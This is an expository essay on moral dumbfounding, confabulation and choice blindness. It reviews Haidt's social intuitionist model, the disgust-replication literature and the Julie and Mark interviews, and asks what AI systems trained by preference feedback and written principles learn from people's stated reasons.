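# Moral dumbfounding, confabulation and choice blindness: do people's stated values show what they value, and what would AI learn from them?

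## Judgments, reasons and values, and how AI learns from what people say

Moral dumbfounding, confabulation and choice blindness are three ways in which what people say about their judgments and choices can fail to match those judgments and choices. Psychologists have studied them mainly to find out how much conscious reasoning contributes to people's decisions. The findings have since entered discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train AI systems partly on what people say they prefer and value.

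For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. The interviews covered acts that offend many people but seem to hurt nobody. In one story, a woman cleaning out her closet finds her old national flag, no longer wants it, cuts it up and uses the rags to clean her bathroom. The interviewers asked how wrong this was and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the respondent, and whether someone should stop or punish the woman. They also asked whether the custom would be bad or just different in a country where people often did this.

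About a third of the adults (34%) wanted the woman stopped or punished, but only 12% named a victim other than the woman, mostly "the country", and 8% thought she might harm herself, mostly through later guilt. When asked for a reason, some respondents just restated the rule, as in "Because you're not supposed to cut up the flag." Only 40% said that witnessing the act would bother them, so the story is mild.

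The interviewers did not argue with respondents' reasons, but suppose one had. A respondent, Ana, says the act is very wrong because it hurts the country. The interviewer points out that the woman was alone, that nobody will ever find out, and that the country is unchanged. Ana grants each point and still thinks the act is very wrong.

### Reasons and causes

Ana's moral judgment is her verdict that the act is wrong. Her stated reason, the one she gives when asked why, is that it hurts the country. The cause of the judgment is whatever produced it, and we can't tell from the conversation what that was. It might have been disgust at the thought of a flag in a toilet, a rule she learned at school, or even the belief about harm that she has now given up, since people often keep believing something after losing their grounds for it. If Ana adds that everyone should honor their country, that is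 a stated value, a general principle or priority that she says she holds.

People's reasons and verdicts regularly match, but this doesn't show that the reasons produced the verdicts. Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb found in 1991 that people who think life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while people who place the beginning later generally did not, and they concluded that such beliefs inform moral judgments. Haidt replied in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001) that the correlation fits the opposite order equally well, since a gut feeling against abortion may come first and lead to the belief about conception. Haidt also proposed that when people cannot observe the causes of their verdicts, they draw their stated reasons from the norms their culture supplies for praising and blaming. On that account, Ana could have known the norm "honor your country" for years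 and sincerely believed it, even if it played no part in her verdict on the flag.

A post-hoc reason is one that a person finds after making a judgment and that did not produce the judgment, though it may still be a good reason. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, gives the example of someone who walks past a beggar in icy rain without giving anything, then sees a friend stop and give. Uncomfortable with the contrast, the person thinks that the beggar would only have spent the money on drugs. The person could admit to having given nothing because it was cold and the wallet was hard to reach, and add that this also happened to be the right thing to do, but that would be unusually detached. More commonly, people claim that they walked on because they were worried about drugs, and so present a justification as if it were an explanation.

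Both versions are rationalization, which means giving reasons after the fact that make a judgment or an act look well founded. Only the version that gets the cause wrong is also confabulation, a sincere but false or ungrounded account of why one judged or acted as one did. Jefferson distinguishes the two by function. Confabulation fills a gap in self-knowledge, while rationalization typically protects a person from an unwelcome conclusion. The two often coincide. *Rationalization is rational* (2022) emphasizes that people often adjust their own beliefs and desires to match the ones they made up. The drug story may therefore be a false account of today's walk and still guide the same person's conduct next week.

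### Three failures

If Ana's reasons have been refuted and she has no reply left, but she has not changed her judgment, hers would be a case of moral dumbfounding. Butterfill's *Moral Dumbfounding* quotes the original definition from an unpublished study of 2000: "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) describes a person who stays committed to a judgment even after admitting that they can offer no reason for it. If this really happens, the judgment does not depend on the reasons the person gave, because they keep it after giving up those reasons.

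The verdict could still have a basis that Ana can't state, just as native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. People who stop arguing may also still have reasons. Ana, for example, may not believe the interviewer's assurance that the country is unharmed. The best-known dumbfounding story concerns consensual incest between a brother and sister, and *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, which re-examines it, refers to the story's "alleged freedom from harm".

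A person who confabulates does have a reason to offer, and believes it. If the interviewer had not pressed her, Ana would have gone home thinking that she condemned the act because of what it did to the country. If disgust caused her verdict, she is mistaken about why she reached it, and anyone who used her explanation to predict her next verdict may well get it wrong. That is a reason to distrust her account of her own mind, but not to think the verdict incorrect or unstable, or to doubt that she cares about her country. Jefferson observes that confabulated reasons are not random, since people offer considerations that might well have applied. So Ana's reason could still be decent evidence of the standards she accepts, even if it is poor evidence of what caused her verdict.

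Dumbfounding and confabulation are easy to confuse, partly because the same interview can contain both. Haidt describes people who offer one reason after another, give up each one, and finally say that they can't explain it but just know the act is wrong. That last remark is the opposite of a confabulation, because the speaker has stopped supplying reasons and accurately reports having none to give.

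Choice blindness means failing to notice that someone has switched one's choice or answer for another. Suppose Ana marks the act "very wrong" on a form, and the experimenter secretly changes the mark to "perfectly OK". She rereads the form, doesn't notice the change, and explains why the woman did nothing wrong. If people really do this, they can fluently and sincerely defend an answer they never gave, and Ana held her first answer loosely enough to miss the switch. But she may still have had a definite opinion when she marked the form. She may have read carelessly or forgotten her answer. Or she may have changed her mind when she saw the altered form, in which case her explanation accurately describes her new view. Philosophers disagree about whether people in such experiments are wrong about their choice or have changed it without realizing.

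Choice blindness may be the most troubling of these failures for anyone who wants to learn from human answers, because it casts doubt on the judgment itself. A dumbfounded or confabulating person may give the same judgment every time, even though their explanation for it is missing or false.

### What "a person's values" can mean

The word "value" has at least three uses, and which one we mean determines whether any of this would show that people's words fail to express their values.

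It can refer to the dispositions that produce a person's judgments, whether or not the person can describe them. To find Ana's dispositions, one would vary the case and see when her verdict changes. Would she mind if the woman had used the flag as a picnic blanket, or if it had been another country's flag? Her own explanation of what bothers her would also be evidence, though perhaps weak.

It can also refer to the principles a person endorses. Here what Ana says carries more weight, because sincerely subscribing to a principle is a large part of holding it. She can hold a principle and still fail to live by it, as people do with most of their principles.

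Then there is what a person would endorse after reflection, with the facts right, enough time, and the best objections heard. Ana might decide that her disgust was no ground for condemning a stranger, and drop the verdict. Or she might decide that she was right all along, and that an act can be wrong without hurting anyone. Nobody can observe this directly in what she says or does now, because it is a prediction about reflection she may never do.

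These can conflict, and the psychology does not settle which of them should count. Haidt says his claim describes how people make moral judgments, not how they ought to make them, and he cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about bad results in public policy. One can therefore accept that intuitions drive most moral judgments and still deny that they are the values worth passing on. A forum post, *How the human psychological program undermines AI alignment*, presents a similar choice for AI developers. A system that copies human behavior would lock in human bias and shortsightedness, while one that aims at people's ideals needs somebody to select and reconcile those ideals. Although behavior differs from moral judgment, a system that faithfully copies either one may copy something people would disown.

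### How human statements reach an AI

The AI systems discussed here are language models. They first learn to predict text from a very large body of human writing, and further training then shapes how they answer. What people say reaches the models as choices, written justifications and written principles.

Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's choices between answers. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use comparisons between answers instead. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and an annotator, a person paid to compare or rate them, marks which is better and often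 by how much. Before training, developers commonly reduce this mark to which answer was preferred, even if the annotator used a scale with several steps.

Developers then use a large set of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The AI writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the AI to make high-scoring answers more likely. The annotators' choices therefore affect how the AI answers requests that no annotator saw.

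The answer an annotator prefers is only better than the alternatives on the screen, as Lambert stresses, and every answer shown may be wrong. Annotators' choices are also not purely personal, because the company buying the data and the firm supplying it agree on detailed instructions about priorities and difficult cases. Ordinary users also supply choices, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up, and many newer projects replace human annotators with another AI model. In its basic form, though, preference training records only the choice, without the reason for it. If Ana were an annotator, she would pick the answer that calls the flag-cutting disrespectful, and the data would not show why.

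The training data would include her reason if the developer also asked her to write a comment. Lambert describes feedback in ordinary language as a richer signal than a bare choice, but one that needs a more complicated set-up and that developers have explored less. The first stage of training exposes the AI to far more justifications, because human writing is full of people explaining why they or others were right. By learning to predict this text, a model also learns which reasons people usually give for which verdicts.

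Written principles are the most general of the three. A developer can write a document, often called a constitution, that states how the AI should behave, and use it in training, for example by having a model judge answers against it. Annotators' instructions are also written principles, so written principles shape the choices used in preference training too. "Respect national symbols" could appear in either text, and whoever wrote it would be professing a value, much as Ana does.

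The argument that connects the psychology to AI covers all of these routes. Hargadon (2026), writing on a personal blog, holds that what people say they value is already a story, produced by layers of the mind that did not evolve to tell the truth, and that training on human feedback or constitutional principles aligns a machine to that story. On this view, people's verdicts come largely from processes they cannot observe, and people mostly construct the reasons and principles they profess afterwards, to make those verdicts look well founded. An AI that learns from what people say would then learn their rationalizations instead of their values.

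## The social intuitionist model: intuition first, reasoning afterwards

The social intuitionist model, which Haidt proposed in 2001, is the best-known statement of the claim that verdicts come first and reasons later. Haidt was arguing against psychologists such as Lawrence Kohlberg, who interviewed people about dilemmas (should a man steal a drug that may save his dying wife?). These psychologists held that people reached their verdicts by conscious reasoning, like a judge who weighs harm, rights and fairness before ruling. Haidt thinks people are more like lawyers, who already have a client and look for arguments that will help.

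Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious, effortful thinking that proceeds in steps. In a moral intuition, a verdict appears in the mind with a sense of good or bad, and the person is unaware of having searched for or weighed evidence. Both processes handle information, so Haidt insists that the distinction is not between thought and emotion. A faint liking or disliking is enough for an intuition.

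### The six links

The first of the model's six links, intuitive judgment, starts with an event that a person sees or hears about and ends with a moral judgment. Ana reads that a woman has cut up a flag, feels a flash of disapproval, and at once takes the act to be wrong. Haidt's evidence for this link came mostly from outside morality. People begin to evaluate words, faces and photographs within a quarter of a second, and the impression they form of a stranger in five seconds is almost identical to the one they form with more time. Haidt defines an intuition as the sudden appearance of a judgment, so the two are barely separate here. His substantive claim is that no conscious reasoning comes before them.

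The second link is post-hoc reasoning, in which a person who has already reached a verdict comes up with arguments for it. When someone asks Ana why the act is wrong, she looks only for reasons that support her verdict. Haidt cites research in which people looked for evidence only on their preferred side and often stopped at the first reason that seemed to make sense.

The next two links in the model run from one person to another. Popular summaries often leave them out, which makes it sound as if reasoning changes nothing. In reasoned persuasion, Ana gives her arguments to her friend Ben, and if they succeed, Ben has a new intuition. Haidt thinks arguments usually succeed by getting the listener to see the matter differently, and so to feel differently about it, rather than by logical force. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech did this with metaphors and images. Social persuasion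 needs no arguments. Ben's intuition shifts just because he learns that Ana, whom he likes, condemns the act, although people in this position sometimes conform only outwardly.

A moral discussion is then a loop, in which Ben reaches a verdict and gives reasons for it, which may in turn affect Ana. Haidt expects their views to converge somewhat if at least one of them started without a strong intuition. If both started with strong and opposite intuitions, they will probably stay where they were or move further apart. So in this model, reasons can change a person's judgment as long as they come from somebody else.

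The last two links allow people to change their own minds, and Haidt thinks both are uncommon. In reasoned judgment, a person reasons her way to a verdict that overrides her intuition. This should happen mainly when the intuition is weak and she has attention to spare. If the intuition is strong, Haidt expects her to voice the reasoned attitude while still holding the intuitive one. In private reflection, thinking about the case sets off a second intuition that competes with the first. Ana might imagine being the woman clearing her closet, feel some sympathy, and then either go with the stronger feeling or apply a rule to decide between them.

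Haidt offered the model only as a "plausible alternative". He acknowledged that earlier research had demonstrated its main links in some areas of judgment, but not necessarily in moral judgment.

### Do feelings drive verdicts?

If a flash of feeling can produce a moral judgment, then adding a feeling without changing the facts should change the judgment. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) tested this in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* with 64 people who were easy to hypnotize. They hypnotized the participants and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word ("take" for half the groups, "often" for the others) and to forget the instruction. The participants then rated six misdeeds, including bribery, shoplifting and sex between second cousins. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, one containing "take" and the other "often", and each participant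 read their own trigger word in half of the stories.

The trigger word made people somewhat harsher about acts they already condemned. Among the 45 participants who had no memory of the instruction, wrongness ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 73.9 with the word and 64.7 without it. In a second experiment, with 63 participants, the averages were closer, at 73.4 and 69.6, and the difference was statistically significant on only one of two tests.

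The second experiment also included a story with nothing wrong in it. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. When the story contained the trigger word, the average rating of how wrong Dan's behavior was rose from 2.7 to 14 out of 100. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something", and another called Dan a "popularity-seeking snob". The experimenters had planted the disgust themselves, so they had good reason to think that Dan's character hadn't caused it. Still, 14 is close to the innocent end of the scale, and few participants can have condemned Dan severely.

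Other researchers later induced disgust with foul smells, filthy desks, unpleasant films and bitter drinks. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished. They expressed each result as d, the difference between the disgusted group and the comparison group in standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The overall effect was 0.11, or about 0.3% of the variation in people's moral judgments. It was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, as expected if researchers and journals tended not to publish null results. After a statistical correction for that bias, the estimate was −0.01.

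Even 0.11 may be too high, because some methods of inducing disgust may also provoke moral disapproval, which could carry over into the next task even if disgust itself has no effect. One popular method was to show participants a film scene in which a drug addict searches a filthy public toilet for his drugs. Viewers may disapprove of the addict as well as feeling disgusted. Similarly, people who have to work at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who put them there.

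Tastes and smells had produced the largest effects in the meta-analysis, so they seemed the most likely to show a real effect. In the original bitter-drink experiment, with 57 participants, people who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged misdeeds far more harshly than people who drank water (d = 1.09) or fruit punch (d = 1.22). Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, with 1,137 participants in 11 samples, using six stories from Wheatley and Haidt's research. The tonic disgusted people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, against 1.4 for water. But the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the punch. The researchers could rule out a difference of 0.3 standard deviations or more in either direction. One of their analyses found harsher judgments after the tonic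 than after water, but the pleasant punch had at least as large an effect, so disgust is a poor explanation.

*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two further samples, 1,412 people in all, in which disgust again had no direct effect on moral judgments. It also had no direct effect among people who pay close attention to their bodily states, the group in which some earlier experiments had found one.

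*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, a newer meta-analysis (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reports a larger effect of disgust on moral judgment, 0.40 across 101 studies. But 49 of those studies were correlational, many comparing people who are easily disgusted with people who are not, and the meta-analysis left out unpublished work. Easily disgusted people do tend to be stricter moral judges, but this doesn't show which comes first. As Landy and Goodwin point out, strict people may notice more of the dirt that others leave behind, and political conservatism could contribute to both traits. The large replications, and the experiments with unpublished results included, are better evidence on whether an unrelated feeling of disgust makes verdicts harsher, and they indicate an effect near zero.

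This weakens what Landy and Goodwin call arguably the best evidence that feelings cause moral judgments, but it is weaker evidence against the model as a whole. The disgust in these experiments had nothing to do with the act being judged, whereas Ana's disgust is about the flag, and people may be good at telling a reaction to an act from a bad taste in the mouth. Anger or sympathy might also matter more than disgust. And since Haidt counts any quick, unreasoned evaluation as an intuition, the first link could hold even if bodily feelings contributed very little. This broad definition also makes the claim harder to test.

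Researchers have also asked whether people's feelings predict their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm do. Haidt reports that in the interviews about the flag and similar acts, people's condemnation was better predicted by whether watching would bother them than by whether they thought anyone was harmed. Landy and Goodwin describe a 2011 study by Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman with the opposite result. Participants read dilemmas in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest, and their verdicts followed their beliefs about which option would do the least harm more closely than they followed their levels of disgust and sympathy. Neither result settles what caused the verdicts, since the verdict may have come first, as with abortion and beliefs about conception.

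### Can reasoning change a verdict?

Experiments that vary the reasoning are more informative. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave participants Haidt's story of consensual incest between siblings, with either a strong or a weak argument for tolerating it. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, so the disgust is no reason to condemn siblings who used contraception. The weak argument was that the siblings had added to the amount of love in the world. Some participants had to answer at once, and others had to think for two minutes first.

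The quality of the argument made little difference among people who answered at once, but among those who had to wait two minutes, people who had read the strong argument found the incest more acceptable than people who had read the weak one. Haidt could call this reasoned persuasion, since the argument came from somebody else. But the participants spent the two minutes alone, and it would be odd for a good argument to need that time if arguments worked only by triggering a quick new feeling. They seem to have been assessing the argument, on a topic where Haidt expected people to be least open to one.

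*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments in which Ng, Luke and Gawronski tested private reasoning more directly, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas. The researchers told some participants to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions. The dilemmas varied in their costs and benefits and in whether acting followed or broke a moral norm. This let the researchers estimate separately how much answers depended on consequences, on norms, and on a general preference for acting or holding back.

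People who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one. In the third experiment, another group reflected on their intuitions before answering and showed no similar increase. Time spent deliberating didn't consistently explain the effect, so the content of people's thinking seems to have mattered. However, nobody controlled which reasons people thought about, so the effect might depend on particular kinds of reasons.

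If reasoning only ever followed the verdict, telling people to think about reasons should not have changed their verdicts. These experiments are therefore evidence that the two links Haidt called rare exist, but weaker evidence of how often people use them. Haidt had already argued that moral interviews create "an unnaturally reasoned form of moral judgment", because a stranger challenges every answer. The same objection applies when an experimenter tells people to think about reasons, since they might seldom do so outside the laboratory.

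Research on whether people reverse their decisions is more favorable to Haidt. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues asked people to choose between two options in a dilemma, then showed them reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other one, or for both, and asked them to choose again. People who saw only opposing reasons were slightly more likely to switch than those who saw only supporting ones, but most people kept their first choice whichever reasons they saw. They also rated the reasons for their own side as better, even when they said they had made the first choice by careful thought.

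This biased rating fits the lawyer comparison. But sticking with a decision isn't always a failure to reason. In a real dilemma there are good reasons for both options, and someone who has already considered the opposing reasons learns little from reading them again. Counting reversals also misses smaller changes in judgment. A person could become much less sure that an act is wrong, as Paxton's participants may have done, and still call it wrong when forced to choose.

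### Where intuitions come from

All these experiments cover a few minutes. Pizarro and Bloom, in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003), objected that reasoning may have shaped people's intuitions long before. People can change what they feel by deciding how to think about a situation, and they can choose which situations to put themselves in. Someone who gives up meat after reading about slaughterhouses might, years later, feel revolted by a steak before forming any thought about animals. An experiment would record a fast intuition followed by a reason, even though the reason had helped produce the intuition. Pizarro and Bloom added that people do deliberate about the moral problems in their own lives, which matter more to them than stories about strangers.

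In his reply, *The Emotional Dog Does Learn New Tricks* (2003), Haidt accepted that people can do these things but disputed how often they do. He thought that few people set out to retrain their own intuitions and that the people around them do most of the shaping, which the model already includes. The remaining disagreement is about frequency, and experiments in which researchers tell people when to think can't resolve it. One would need to follow people over months or years to see whether their intuitions came to match reasons they had accepted earlier.

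The philosopher Peter Railton, in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), questioned whether an intuition needs earlier reasoning to be intelligent. He describes the emotional system as one that learns, building up expectations from experience and adjusting them when things turn out differently. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before being able to say what is wrong, and the unease may reflect experience with hundreds of earlier patients. Moral intuitions could likewise be responses to evidence that the person can't put into words. Salvo and colleagues cite later work by Railton for the view that morality is largely learned, and suggest that people may also learn to connect disgust with wrongdoing.

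Research on what moral judgments depend on makes this more plausible. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) describes an experiment by Fiery Cushman about Jenny, who is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed she would, and whether she did. Judgments of wrongness depended on what Jenny wanted and believed, and hardly at all on whether the partner got burned. Guglielmo cautions that knowing which information people use doesn't show whether they use it by intuition or by deliberation. But some of this sensitivity to intentions is present at eight months, when babies prefer someone who means to help over someone who means to harm, and they can hardly have formed that preference by reasoning in words.

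Railton and Haidt agree more than their titles suggest, since Haidt also described intuition as "generally quite accurate". It's less clear what corrects a moral intuition that has gone wrong. The nurse finds out whether the patient got worse, but Ana may never find out anything that counts against her judgment about the flag. If everyone she grew up with felt as she does, she'll have learned their reaction whether or not it was justified.

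### Which claims stand

It is still plausible that people make many moral judgments before any conscious reasoning, and the failed disgust replications do little to weaken that idea. The stronger claim that bodily feelings drive those judgments has lost much of its experimental support. Haidt was right that people favor their own side when they assess reasons, and that seeing opposing reasons seldom makes them reverse a decision. The claim that they rarely change their judgments by thinking alone is still unproven. People's judgments do shift when experimenters give them time to think or ask them to, but nobody in these debates has measured how often that happens in ordinary life.

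These experiments test the second link least, though it matters most for understanding the reasons people state. They vary what people feel or think about before judging, then record the verdict. Except for a few written comments about Dan, they don't compare the reason a person gives with what caused the judgment. Someone can reach a verdict quickly and still know what about the act prompted it. To show that people mostly make up their reasons afterwards, one needs cases in which people keep their verdict after their reasons fail, or in which the experimenter knows the cause and the person gets it wrong.

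## Moral dumbfounding: the original interviews, the challenge and later measurements

The most famous test of whether people keep a moral verdict after their reasons have failed is a set of interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy described the interviews in *Moral dumbfounding: when intuition finds no reason* (2000), a 29-page report in a Lund University psychology department series. The report never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Its best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister traveling in France on college vacation. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide that it would be fun to make love. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. The interviewer asked whether it was OK for them to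 make love.

The researchers left any harm out of the story because they expected Western participants to justify their condemnation by pointing to harm. The interviewer then played devil's advocate, answering that no harm had been done if a participant brought up inbreeding or emotional damage, and that disgust didn't make the act wrong if a participant called it disgusting.

At the start, 20% of the students said the act was OK, and by the end 32% did, a change of three or four people in this small group. The others kept condemning the act, often while frowning or making declarations such as "It's just wrong to do that!" Haidt argued that a flash of revulsion had produced their verdict, so refuting their reasons did not change it.

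*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* treats the remaining 68% as the rate of dumbfounding that the interviews imply. This figure probably overstates the share of people who had no reasons, because it includes anyone who still had an argument that the interviewer hadn't answered.

Most people would get flustered if a stranger attacked everything they said, so for comparison the researchers also asked about Heinz, the man in Kohlberg's dilemma who steals a drug to save his wife. They expected people to have reasons ready for that case. Participants made the fewest statements that they couldn't explain themselves when discussing Heinz, and significantly more when discussing the incest story, a story about cannibalism and a request to sell their soul. Butterfill also mentions a second experiment, in which a distracting mental task made people more dumbfounded but left their verdicts unchanged.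 This is what one would expect if finding reasons takes effort and reaching the verdict doesn't, but the researchers never fully reported the experiment, so it is little more than an anecdote.

### Did anyone believe that the act was harmless?

Readers don't have to believe a story's claim that nobody is harmed. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson called the contraception a "red herring", since the obvious danger is that Julie and Mark will ruin their relationship as siblings. He thought their behavior was reckless even if it turned out well, and suspected that the students who seemed dumbfounded had just given up arguing with someone in authority. In the cannibalism story, a research assistant named Jennifer takes home and cooks some flesh from a donated body that is about to be cremated. Jacobson pointed out that fewer people would donate their bodies to the lab if this became known.

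The psychologists Gray, Schein and Ward reported in 2014 that people perceive harm even in acts that researchers designed to have no victim, such as sex with a corpse or covering a Bible with feces. If that is right, an interviewer who says that nobody was hurt may stop participants from citing harm as their reason without changing their belief that the act was harmful.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman tested this in 2015, in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. They first asked 24 students to read the story and rate from 0 to 100 how believable its assurances were. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They doubted that Julie and Mark would never have sex again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for them or the people close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of these assurances at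 40 or below.

An interviewer might still have talked people out of such doubts, so the researchers next interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom said the act was not OK. These 21 could choose reasons from a printed list and add their own. The list included claims that the act would harm the siblings or people close to them, and weaker claims that it could have harmed them. The interviewer then recited the story's precautions and concluded, "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur."

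Most of the students showed the usual signs of dumbfounding. None of the 19 who heard this speech changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they picked from the list fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong.

The interviewer then asked what they actually believed. All 21 said they couldn't believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 couldn't believe that the relationship would be unaffected. When the interviewer pointed this out to the 17 students who had most clearly contradicted themselves, all of them agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. About a third couldn't say why they had dropped them. Most of the others said they had felt pressed to do so, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

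The interview changed what the students were willing to say much more than what they believed. They dropped some reasons that the speech didn't address. An act that hurt no one could still have hurt someone, which is why we blame a drunk driver who gets home safely. Ten students had also said that incest is wrong in itself, and seven of them still said they were dumbfounded after hearing that there was no harm.

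Participants could make that declaration easily, since they only had to pick a ready-made sentence from the page. A deeper problem is that they may have believed Julie and Mark would suffer because they had already judged the act wrong. Gray and colleagues think people quickly infer harm when they see something wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that the students sincerely held the belief wherever it came from, so they did have reasons. This is a good reply to the claim that people condemn the act for no reason they can see, but a weaker one to Haidt's larger theory, in which a sincere belief about harm could still be a post-hoc reason.

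### One in fifty-three

To get a stricter count, the researchers surveyed 53 students several times over a semester. The students first said whether the act was OK. Four weeks later they said whether they could believe it was harmless, and which of two principles they identified with. One principle was that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong only if somebody is harmed, and the other was that it is "inherently wrong even in situations where no one is harmed". The delay made the students less likely to adjust their beliefs to fit their earlier verdict.

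Fourteen students believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless violations were acceptable. The researchers argued that only these 14 lacked a reason to condemn Julie and Mark, and ten of them did not condemn the pair. The researchers interviewed the other four. One withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle that only harm matters, and a third explained that by "not OK" he had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth, one of the 53 participants (1.9%), saw the inconsistency but kept to his answers.

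The same figures can also be read as showing that verdicts went along with reasons quite closely. About 36 of the 53 students condemned the act. Roughly 82% of the 39 who had at least one of the two reasons available condemned it, compared with 29% of the 14 who had neither. The belief about the siblings' relationship also predicted condemnation better than students' reports of physical disgust, such as nausea or gagging. But these are correlations, and the students gave their verdicts first, so their beliefs may have followed from their verdicts.

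The count also depends on treating "it's inherently wrong" as a reason. Haidt's group had taken statements like "It's immoral" as a sign that someone had run out of reasons. In the survey, 20 students wrote something of this kind, and they were more likely than the others to endorse the principle that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong. Royzman and colleagues therefore read such remarks as short, clumsy statements of a principle. When they asked people to defend the principle, 71% of those who held it appealed to bad consequences for people in general. Some of the students who mentioned inbreeding in the original interviews may likewise have been explaining why there is a rule against incest, rather than predicting that Julie and Mark would have a disabled child.

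Royzman and colleagues gave the story of the woman who cut up her flag to 26 students, of whom 27% thought the act morally wrong. Those who did mostly appealed to what the flag stands for and to respect for the nation's history. If Ana had given these reasons for condemning the woman, instead of claiming that the country was hurt, the interviewer's assurances that nobody would ever find out would have been irrelevant. She might have struggled to say why a piece of cloth deserves respect, but most people would struggle to justify their basic principles, including the principle that harm is bad.

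Similarly, in one task of the original study, people refused to drink juice after the researchers had briefly dipped a sterilized cockroach in it. The researchers described people who kept refusing as dumbfounded, because the juice posed no risk of disease. But it would still have been unpleasant to drink, which is a good reason to refuse it.

### The risk of harm

A person can also accept every word of the story and still have a reason to condemn Julie and Mark. Stanley and colleagues (2019) suggest that people condemn the siblings for taking a risk, since they couldn't have known that everything would turn out well. To test this, the researchers changed the couple to first cousins, which left more room for opinions to differ, and asked 238 people how likely the act had been to cause harm. The more likely people thought harm had been, the more wrong they rated the act, with a correlation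 of 0.64 for the cousins' story and 0.42 for Jennifer's story.

In two follow-up experiments with six stories in total, perceived risk again predicted condemnation, but disgust predicted it more strongly in five of the six. In the story about the cousins, wrongness had a correlation of 0.80 with disgust and 0.61 with risk. These correlations can't show which of the three came first.

Stanley and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 636 people. Before judging the act, some read about three ways it could have caused harm, such as the birth control failing or the relatives finding out. Others read about three irrelevant ways things could have been different, such as the cabin being in the mountains instead of near the beach. The reminders of possible harm raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale for the cousins, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for Jennifer.

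These increases are modest, and people who read only about mountains and similar topics already condemned Jennifer strongly. So the experiment shows that people consider risk when someone draws their attention to it, but not that risk explains most of their original verdict. Still, it is direct evidence that a reason can affect judgments about acts that researchers chose because reasons supposedly don't apply to them. The original interviews did not test disgust this way, because nobody varied how disgusted the participants were.

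Some recent work still makes the older assumption. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a preprint, uses dumbfounding stories to study the moral judgments of three OpenAI language models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. It takes human judgment to be "fundamentally intuitive and affect-driven" and describes the acts in the stories as harmless. If human participants don't accept that the acts are harmless, a difference between their answers and a model's might only reflect how literally each takes the story.

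### Endorsing a reason and judging by it

Psychologists had discussed the interviews for more than fifteen years before anyone directly replicated them. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) interviewed people about four stories and challenged their reasons. The interviewees admitted having no reason 17% of the time, and 9% of the time they offered only an unsupported declaration such as "it's just wrong".

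The researchers then moved the task to a computer, where the rate depended on what they counted as dumbfounding. When participants could select an unsupported declaration as their answer, a large share did. When the option was instead an explicit admission of having no reason, 20% of college participants and 16% of online workers selected it. Adding people who typed an unsupported declaration in their own words brought these figures to 32% and 24%. In an earlier study by Haidt and Hersh, which Stanley and colleagues cite, the share of dumbfounded participants ranged from 7% to 60%, depending on which of eight stories was used and on participants' politics.

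The same group, McHugh, McGann and colleagues, replied to Royzman in 2020. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, they object that people will agree with a reason someone gives them even if it played no part in their judgment. In their example, John suggests a swim, and Pat says no because changing, drying and washing afterwards is too much effort. John then remembers that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. Pat sincerely endorses this reason, but he turned down the swim before hearing it.

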